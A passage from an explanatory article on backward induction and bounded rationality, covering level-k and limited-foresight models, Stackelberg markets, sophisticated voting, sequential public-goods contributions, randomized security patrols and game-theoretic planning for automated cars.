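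Critics object that the general theory can fit any behaviour, which is true if we may choose a different pattern of random errors for every move. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally assume the same pattern for all moves, and usually one *λ* for several games, which rules out most behaviour.

### Players who look only a short way ahead

Other models assume that players choose well given their expectations, but that those expectations are limited or wrong. *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) describes two players who take turns forever. Each maximises their average payoff over a fixed number of coming rounds, which they forecast correctly. When each player has finitely many moves to choose from, a solution always exists, and play eventually repeats in a cycle.

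Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, gives an example with one person and up to three decisions. She can take 1 and stop, or take 0 and continue. If she continues, she chooses between two branches:

- One pays 2 now and then −1/2 or −1, as she chooses.
- The other pays 0 now and then 2 or −1, as she chooses.

Her best plan is to continue, take the second branch and finish with the 2. But suppose she can forecast only one decision beyond the current one. She knows from experience that she would take the second branch, but treats the decision after that as a coin toss. Continuing then seems worth (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2, so she stops and takes 1.

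Players with limited foresight can still make the moves that backward induction predicts. In the six-decision centipede game from the section on beliefs, suppose each player correctly forecasts only the next decision. That is enough, because a player who expects the other to stop next does better by stopping now. The first player therefore stops at the first decision, and the same is true in a centipede game of any length.

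The result changes if players have no experience and have to work out the next move. At decision 1, Player 1 might treat every decision from 3 onwards as a coin toss, which gives average payoffs of 3.25 for her and 2.56 for Player 2. Player 2 would then rather continue than stop for 2, so she expects him to continue and continues herself. The same reasoning takes the players to decision 4. In a long centipede game, short foresight therefore predicts that experienced players will stop immediately but beginners will continue for many rounds.

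Short foresight can even help the players in some long games. Jehiel (2001) applies this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*.

### Players who expect others to think less

Level-*k* models start with a level-0 player, who chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the three-player game, a level-1 Player 1 expects each later player to choose either move with equal probability, and picks L. A level-2 Player 1 picks R because it expects Players 2 and 3 to be level-1 players, who already choose as backward induction predicts.

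Longer games need more levels. As Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, point out, the level-*k* rule agrees with backward induction in any game with *k* or fewer subgames. In the six-decision centipede game, the players plan to stop as follows:

| Level | Player 1 first stops at decision | Player 2 first stops at decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or never (she is indifferent) | 6 |
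| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

If two level-3 players meet, the game ends at decision 4. In a game with a hundred decisions, they would continue until close to the end. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) say in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that people in experiments reach a depth of about four at most.

A level-*k* player can also see an opponent make a move that he thought impossible. For example, a level-7 Player 2 expects Player 1 to be level 6 and to stop at once. If Player 1 continues instead, Player 2 keeps this belief in the basic model, even though it has proved false.

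In *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, Lin and Palfrey (2024) avoid this by having each player consider all the lower levels and update the probability of each after every move. Suppose Player 2 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Player 1 is level 0, and that she would certainly continue early on if she were any higher level. A level-0 player continues only half the time, so after she continues once, the chance that she is level 0 falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 percent. After she continues three times, it is 3 percent, so he has less reason to hope that she will continue by accident near the end.

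Lin and Palfrey prove that in centipede games whose payoffs grow steadily at a moderate rate, a player must be at least one level higher to stop one decision earlier. With a hundred decisions, only a player of level 100 or higher would stop at the first, and for some mixtures of levels among the players, nobody would. More thinking doesn't always lead to backward induction in this model. In one example, players at every level above 0 avoid the backward-induction path.

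In Ho and Su's model, players learn only between games. Ho and Su argue that if players also learned during a game, a Player 2 who expected Player 1 to stop but saw her continue would think less of her reasoning and continue more himself, which doesn't fit the data they used. In Lin and Palfrey's model, learning during the game can make players continue less, because it makes a random opponent seem less likely. Their model predicts that many centipede games end sooner when people move in turn than when they write down plans. Data from an earlier experiment support this in the three games where the model clearly predicts it, though only weakly in one.

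### Exploiting mistakes or playing safe

In the tree we used for alpha-beta pruning, where Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 gains, Player 1 gets 5 from opening with L if Player 2 replies correctly and 8 if he errs. Opening with R gives her 4 if he replies correctly and 9 if he errs. Suppose that in past games he never erred after L but erred 30 percent of the time after R. R then averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, so she can expect to gain half a point by playing R instead of the equilibrium move, L.

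If the estimate is wrong, she gets 4 when she could have had 5. Player 2 might even have made mistakes on purpose in earlier low-stakes games so that she would open with R when more was at stake.

The best move also depends on the model of mistakes. Under the logit rule, R is never the best move here, whatever *λ* is. Player 2 loses more from a mistake after R than after L, so the rule predicts that he errs less often after R.

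A model can also mislead when its averages are correct. In an example by Jehiel, Player 1 chooses first, Player 2 second and Player 1 again third:

```
   1        2        3
  P1 ----> P2 ----> P1 ----> (0, 4)
   |        |        |
(-1, 0)  (8/3, 2)  (2, 1)
```

Player 1 always continues at her first decision and stops at her second. Player 2 has learned only that she continues half the time overall. He therefore expects (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 from continuing, which is more than the 2 he would get by stopping, so he continues. She then stops, and he gets 1. The one-half average is accurate, but it combines two decisions at which she behaves differently.

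Working out how an opponent reasons can be harder than finding the best reply. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models on games with simultaneous moves. The models usually replied well when given the number of steps in the opponent's reasoning, but did much worse when they had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Most of their errors came from assuming the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating the best reply.

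Player 1 can limit the risk by allowing for doubt about her estimate. If the estimate is right with probability *w*, and otherwise Player 2 never errs, R averages 4 + 1.5*w*, which exceeds 5 only if *w* is above 2/3. She can also choose R only one time in five, which gains 0.1 on average if the estimate is right and loses at most 0.2 on average if it is wrong.

If they play twice, she can wait for him to make a mistake before taking a risk. She opens with L in the first game, and with R in the second only if he made a mistake in the first that gave her 8. In that case she gets at least 8 + 4 = 12 in total, more than the 10 she could guarantee by opening with L both times.

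All of these precautions rely on a guarantee specific to two-player zero-sum games. If Player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy, Player 2's mistakes can only raise her payoff or leave it unchanged. To see why, let *s₁* and *s₂* be equilibrium strategies. Because *s₂* is a best response to *s₁*, no other strategy gives Player 2 more against *s₁*. The game is zero-sum, so no other strategy of his gives Player 1 less. Hence *p₁*(*s₁*, *t₂*) ≥ *p₁*(*s₁*, *s₂*) for every Player 2 strategy *t₂*.

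The second step fails when the players' interests aren't opposed, because a move that lowers Player 2's payoff can lower Player 1's even more. In the entry game, the entrant expects a payoff of 1 from entering, but it gets −1 if the incumbent fights by mistake. If the incumbent makes this mistake with probability *e*, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 1 − 2*e*, so it should stay out when *e* is above 1/2.

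With three players, backward induction doesn't guarantee a player her predicted payoff, even if the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose Player 1 can stop, with payoffs (0, 0, 0), or let Player 2 choose between (1, 1, −2) and (−2, 0, 2). By backward induction, she should continue and get 1. If Player 2 mistakenly chooses (−2, 0, 2), he gets 1 less than predicted, she gets 3 less, and Player 3 gets 4 more.

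When later players may make mistakes, the backward-induction move may not be the safe one. In the first three-player game, L is the safe move, and Player 1 should choose R, the backward-induction move, only if she is fairly confident that the others will choose as predicted.

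## Where the method is used: markets, voting, public goods and security

People use backward induction for bargaining, board games and market entry, and also for decisions in which one side moves first and can't easily reverse its move. Most of these games have only two or three stages, so the first mover has to predict only one round of replies. Experiments often confirm the predicted effect of moving first on total output or total giving, but seldom the predicted division of the gains, because many second movers will accept a loss to punish a greedy first mover.

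### Markets with a leader

Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce. If they produce *q₁* and *q₂* units, the price is 12 − *q₁* − *q₂*. Firm 1 chooses its output first, and Firm 2 sees it before choosing its own.

We start with Firm 2, whose profit is *q₂*(12 − *q₁* − *q₂*). This profit is zero if *q₂* is 0 or 12 − *q₁*, and largest halfway between, so Firm 2's reply is (12 − *q₁*)/2. Putting this reply into Firm 1's profit gives *q₁*(12 − *q₁*)/2, which is largest at *q₁* = 6. Firm 2 then makes 3 units, and the price is 3.

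| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses first | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 chooses first but expects 3 units whatever it does | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 16.9 | 14.1 |

The last row shows why Firm 1 has to predict Firm 2's whole reply function. If Firm 1 treated Firm 2's output in the solution, 3 units, as fixed, it would cut its own output from 6 to 4.5 and expect a profit of 20.25. But Firm 2 would respond by making more, and Firm 1 would earn less than the 18 it gets from making 6.

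Firm 1 must also be unable to change its output later. Once Firm 2 has made its 3 units, Firm 1 would prefer to have made only 4.5. If Firm 2 suspected that Firm 1 could still cut back, it would produce more, and the advantage of moving first would shrink.

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published this model in 1934. Kamiński points out that backward induction is implicit in it, because the game has other Nash equilibria that only backward reasoning removes. In one of these, Firm 2 plans to make 4 units if Firm 1 makes 4, and otherwise to flood the market until the price falls to zero, so Firm 1's best response is to make 4. Firm 2's threat is as empty as the incumbent's threat to fight an entrant. If Firm 1 had already made 6 units, Firm 2 would earn nothing by flooding the market, when it could earn 9 by making fewer units.

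The long-running dispute about what rational players believe after an unexpected move hardly affects this game. The follower sees the leader's move and nobody moves after him, so he doesn't need to work out why she made it. Battigalli notes that if the follower always has a single best reply, backward induction gives the same answer as every version of rationalizability.

Followers in experiments don't always choose the most profitable reply. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, compared markets with a leader to markets in which both firms choose at once. Markets with a leader produced more, as the model predicts (9 units instead of 8 in our example), which is good for buyers. But followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit being first, and leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the model's optimal quantity.

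In our example, punishing Firm 1 costs Firm 2 little. If Firm 1 makes 6 units and Firm 2 responds with 4 instead of 3, Firm 2's profit falls from 9 to 8, while Firm 1's falls from 18 to 12. If Firm 1 expects this response, it should make 4 units and earn 16.

### Voting in stages

A committee of three chooses between candidates A, B and C. It first votes on A against B, and then on the winner against C. The members rank the candidates as follows:

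| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | A | B | C |
| **Voter 2** | B | C | A |
| **Voter 3** | C | A | B |

Suppose everyone votes sincerely, choosing the candidate they like better in each pair. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins the first vote. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the committee elects C.

Voters who look ahead start from the final vote, where C would beat A but lose to B. Choosing A in the first vote would therefore lead to C winning, while choosing B would lead to B winning. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so they vote for B in both rounds, and B wins. Voter 1 votes against her favourite, A, in the first round because A would lose the final to C, whom she likes least.

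Choosing a vote by predicting later votes is called sophisticated voting, a term from Farquharson's *Theory of voting* (1969). Farquharson's analysis, like ours, uses only the order in which voters rank the outcomes. In *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, McKelvey and Niemi (1978) treated a series of two-way votes as a game in stages. We can solve this game by replacing each vote with the result it leads to.

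We have assumed that each member votes as if her vote could decide the result. Without this assumption, almost any result could be an equilibrium when members vote simultaneously, because one person can't overturn a unanimous vote. Hummel's *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas* also considers committees whose members vote one after another. If everyone sees the earlier votes, the game has perfect information, and the ordinary recursion applies to each individual vote.

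The order of the votes affects the result whether or not the members look ahead:

| First vote | Then the winner faces | Sincere voters elect | Voters who look ahead elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C | C | B |
| B or C | A | A | C |
| A or C | B | B | A |

The candidate who enters last always wins if members vote sincerely and never wins if they look ahead. A chair who sets the order can get any of the three elected in either case, but needs to know whether the members will look ahead. A chair who wants C and expects sincere voting would put C last, but B would win if the members looked ahead.

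These rankings are a special case, because each candidate loses to one of the others. In many committees, one candidate, called the Condorcet winner, would beat every other in a two-way vote. Sincere voting can fail to elect this candidate. Suppose a committee first decides whether to appoint A, and chooses between B and C only if it rejects A. Its three members rank the candidates A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A would beat either rival by two votes to one. But if members support A in the first vote only when A is their favourite, A loses by two votes to one, and B then beats C.

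Members who look ahead know that rejecting A leads to B. The first and third members prefer A to B, so the committee appoints A. Voters who look ahead elect the Condorcet winner in every series of two-way votes in which that candidate is available. At each vote, starting from the last, if only one branch leads to the Condorcet winner, a majority picks that branch. Niemi and Frank (1985) found that sophisticated voting, as they define it, also picks Condorcet winners more often than sincere voting when ballots offer more than two options, and they regard this as an improvement.

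Voters need a lot of information to look ahead. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* applies backward induction to a series of majority votes on separate issues, and assumes common knowledge of the order of the votes and of everyone's preferences and rationality. Without that knowledge, sincere voting may be better. In the first committee, suppose Voter 1 values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and is sure that B would beat C. If she thinks A has a probability *r* of beating C in the final, a first-round win for A is worth 2*r* to her and a win for B is worth 1. She should vote sincerely if *r* is above 1/2.

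People also need practice at reasoning backward. Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt reported in 1989 that members of experimental committees voted sincerely at first, even when they knew one another's preferences, and began to vote strategically only after several meetings with the same agenda.

### Giving to a public good

A public good is something everyone can use regardless of who pays for it, such as a park or a free radio station. In 1994 the economist Hal Varian predicted that people who contribute to a public good one after another will provide no more of it than people who contribute at the same time, and may provide less.

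In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction with 192 students in pairs. Each player had 17 tokens and could keep them or put them in a shared account. Players earned 50 points for each token they kept. Tokens in the shared account earned points for both players, but each additional token earned less than the one before. One player in each pair, called HIGH, gained more from the account than the other, called LOW.

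If nobody else gave, HIGH would want to put in 15 tokens and LOW would want to put in 6. A second mover tops up the account to the level she wants, so until that level is reached, each token from the first mover replaces one the second mover would have given. The first mover's only sensible choices are therefore to give nothing or to give the whole amount she herself would want.

- If LOW moves first, he gives nothing and HIGH gives 15. LOW earns 1,555 points and HIGH earns 1,150.
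- If HIGH moves first, she earns 1,150 by giving 15. If she gives nothing, LOW puts in 6 and she earns 1,340, so she gives nothing.

If they choose at the same time, HIGH can't exploit LOW in this way. In the only equilibrium, HIGH gives 15 tokens and LOW gives nothing, because each choice is the best response to the other. Letting HIGH go first therefore cuts the predicted total from 15 tokens to 6.

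| Who moves first | Predicted total | Average total in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 |
| LOW | 15 | 13.3 |
| HIGH | 6 | 10.2 |

The total was lowest when HIGH moved first, as Varian predicted, and the difference persisted through all 15 rounds. In an earlier experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues, the effect of move order disappeared with practice, but the predicted difference was only one token.

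Backward induction predicted the division of the cost much less accurately. Only 7 percent of games ended exactly as it predicts when HIGH moved first, and only 4 percent when LOW moved first. First movers didn't get their predicted advantage, because second movers often gave less than their best reply after a small first gift. This happened in 49 percent of games where LOW moved first.

As in the market, a second mover can punish the first mover while losing little herself. If LOW gives nothing and HIGH puts in 10 tokens instead of 15, HIGH loses about 34 points and LOW loses about 191, based on the payoff formula Gächter and colleagues used. Second movers also sometimes gave more than their best reply, but such generosity became rarer over the rounds, while punishment became more common.

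In another version of the game, Gächter and colleagues reduced LOW's return from the account. LOW would now contribute only about 2 tokens if HIGH gave nothing, so HIGH does best to give 15 even when she moves first. Players' choices were close to this prediction. Sharing the cost more equally would have required LOW to reward HIGH by giving more than his best reply, and few LOW players did. Backward induction predicted well when a fairer result depended on second movers being generous, and badly when they could achieve it by punishing.

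Varian also showed that the person who cares less about the good will pay more to move first. In the first version of Gächter and colleagues' game, LOW gets 1,555 points by moving first and 890 by moving second, so he would pay up to 665 for the first move. HIGH would pay only 190, the difference between 1,340 and 1,150. An auction would therefore give LOW the first move and lead to the larger total.

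Players who choose when to give may avoid the harmful order without an auction. Subjects in *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) avoided the order in which the person who values the good more commits first to a low gift. In a model by Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton (2025), both players dislike moving second so much that they give at the same time, which raises the total given.

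Differences in wealth can remove the effect of the order altogether. Suppose three people have 60 tokens between them, and each person's payoff is the number of tokens they keep multiplied by the number that all three give. We let the richest person move first, or any one of them if they are equally rich, and the other two then choose together:

| Tokens at the start | Total if all give at once | Total if the richest gives first |
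|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 15 | 13.3 |
| 40, 10, 10 | 20 | 20 |

With equal wealth, the first mover gives nothing and lets the others pay. Giving nothing isn't worthwhile with the unequal split, because the others would give too little. The rich person gives 20 tokens under either rule, and the other two give nothing. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* reports a similar result for two donors, who don't care about the timing when their incomes are extremely unequal.

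*Simultaneous and Sequential Provision under Endowment Heterogeneity* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment on this question by researchers in Japan. It also uses groups of three in which the richest member leads and the other two follow together. The payoffs are of the same general type as in our example, known as Cobb–Douglas preferences. The experiment varies how a fixed number of tokens is divided within the group and tests Varian's prediction. Most earlier experiments with unequal wealth had everyone give at the same time, so they couldn't separate the effect of the order of giving from that of inequality.

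Fundraisers often do the opposite of what Varian's result recommends and announce a large gift first. One explanation is that donors know less than the model assumes. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) shows that if people don't know how much others value the good, early givers are more careful about relying on later ones, and the expected total can be higher when people give in turn. Later donors can also learn about the cause from an early gift. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment by Potters and colleagues in which giving in turn raised the total when only the leader knew how much the good was worth, but not when both players knew.

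Backward induction can also help design a better game. Varian added an earlier stage in which each of two people chooses a rate at which to subsidise the other's gifts. In the case he analysed, the only subgame perfect equilibrium leads to the amount of the public good that is best for the two people together. If they have the same preferences, each pays half the cost of the other's gifts. An unsubsidised gift costs the giver a dollar for each dollar given, so a person can get more of the good more cheaply by paying a small part of the other's gift. Each person raises the subsidy until the two ways cost the same.

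### Patrols that an attacker can watch

An attacker can watch police or guards for weeks before choosing a target, so their routines are hard to keep secret. The patrol schedule is therefore the first move in a game, and the attack is the second. The attacker can eventually learn how often guards visit each place, but he can't learn where they will be tomorrow if they choose each day's route at random.

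Suppose an airport can guard one of its two terminals each day. If an attack succeeds at Terminal 1, the airport loses 8 and the attacker gains 2. If it succeeds at Terminal 2, the airport loses 2 and the attacker gains 1. If he attacks the guarded terminal, he loses 1 and the airport loses nothing.

Let *p* be the probability that the guards are at Terminal 1. The attacker expects a payoff of 2 − 3*p* from attacking Terminal 1 and 2*p* − 1 from attacking Terminal 2. He prefers Terminal 1 if *p* is below 0.6 and Terminal 2 if it is above.

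| Schedule | Attacker's average at Terminal 1 | Attacker's average at Terminal 2 | He attacks | Airport's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard Terminal 1 | −1 | 1 | Terminal 2 | 2 |
| Always guard Terminal 2 | 2 | −1 | Terminal 1 | 8 |
| Half the days each | 0.5 | 0 | Terminal 1 | 4 |
| Terminal 1 on 61% of days | 0.17 | 0.22 | Terminal 2 | 1.22 |

The airport should guard Terminal 1 just over 60 percent of the time. The attacker then chooses the less valuable terminal, where he still has a good chance of meeting the guards. At exactly 60 percent he is indifferent between the terminals, and researchers usually assume that he picks the one the airport prefers. The airport can get as close to that result as it likes by guarding Terminal 1 slightly more than 60 percent of the time.

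The plan works only if the airport commits to it. Otherwise, if the airport expected an attack on Terminal 2, it would want to guard Terminal 2 every day, and the attacker would foresee this and switch to Terminal 1. If the two sides chose at the same time, the only equilibrium would have the airport guard Terminal 1 with probability 0.6 and the attacker strike there with probability 0.2, and the airport's average loss would be 1.6. Committing to almost the same schedule reduces that loss to about 1.2. The airport benefits from giving up the freedom to react, just as Firm 1 benefits from being unable to cut its output.

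Several American agencies have used programs that compute such schedules. Los Angeles International Airport began using one called ARMOR in 2007 to place road checkpoints and plan dog patrols. In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using another, PROTECT, for its boats in the port of Boston. PROTECT predicts the attacker's choice with the logit rule, which allows for the attacker making mistakes.

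PROTECT's developers, including Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, published their evidence in 2012. Patrol records showed a recognisable pattern before PROTECT was introduced and no obvious one afterwards. A Coast Guard team that takes the attacker's point of view judged that the port deterred attacks better with PROTECT than before. The evidence is indirect because attacks on ports are so rare that nobody can count how many the schedule prevented.

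Fare dodging is common enough to measure. In 2014, Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues reported a controlled experiment on Los Angeles trains in which schedules from a game of this kind did better than the alternative. This result supports using the method against fare dodgers. It is weaker evidence for using it against terrorists, who may prepare for months and have goals that a payoff table misrepresents.

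### Driving among people

An automated car that wants to change lanes also moves first, and the driver behind it then decides how to react. Suppose the payoffs, with the car's listed first, are:

```
Car --- wait ----- (1, 3)
    |
    +-- merge --- Driver --- slow down ---- (3, 2)
                         |
                         +-- keep speed --- (-10, -10)
```

A simple planning program predicts that the driver will keep going at the same speed whatever the car does. It therefore calculates a payoff of −10 for merging, so the car waits and may never find a gap in heavy traffic. Backward induction predicts that the driver will slow down, because the driver gets 2 by slowing down and −10 otherwise, so the car should merge.

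The car shouldn't rely completely on the driver slowing down, since he may be looking at a phone. If he fails to slow down with probability *e*, merging is worth 3 − 13*e* on average, which is more than 1 only if *e* is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. Engineers would set a far larger penalty for a crash, which lowers this limit. A car can reduce the risk by edging towards the line first and merging only if the driver makes room.

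Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry and colleagues built a planner of this kind in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They first used recorded driving to estimate what drivers want, such as speed, staying in lane and keeping their distance. The program predicts the driver's best reply to each plan the car might follow over the next few moments, then picks the plan with the best result for the car. The car carries out only the first step, observes what the driver does and plans again.

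In a driving simulator, the method produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car pulled in front of a human driver to make them slow down, and at a crossing it rolled back a little so that the driver would go first. People in the simulator reacted broadly as the program had predicted.

The planner looks only a short way ahead, so it can miss the benefits of a longer manoeuvre such as overtaking. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues combined it with a simplified game that covers a longer period, which they solved backward from its end. The short-range planner uses the resulting continuation values to judge how good each position is likely to be later, as a chess program uses its estimates.

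Both planners also treat the car as the leader, but drivers may not accept the role of follower for long. If people learn that automated cars always brake to avoid a collision, a driver can pull out first and leave the car to react. The driver is then the leader, and predictions based on how people behaved before they learned this will be wrong.
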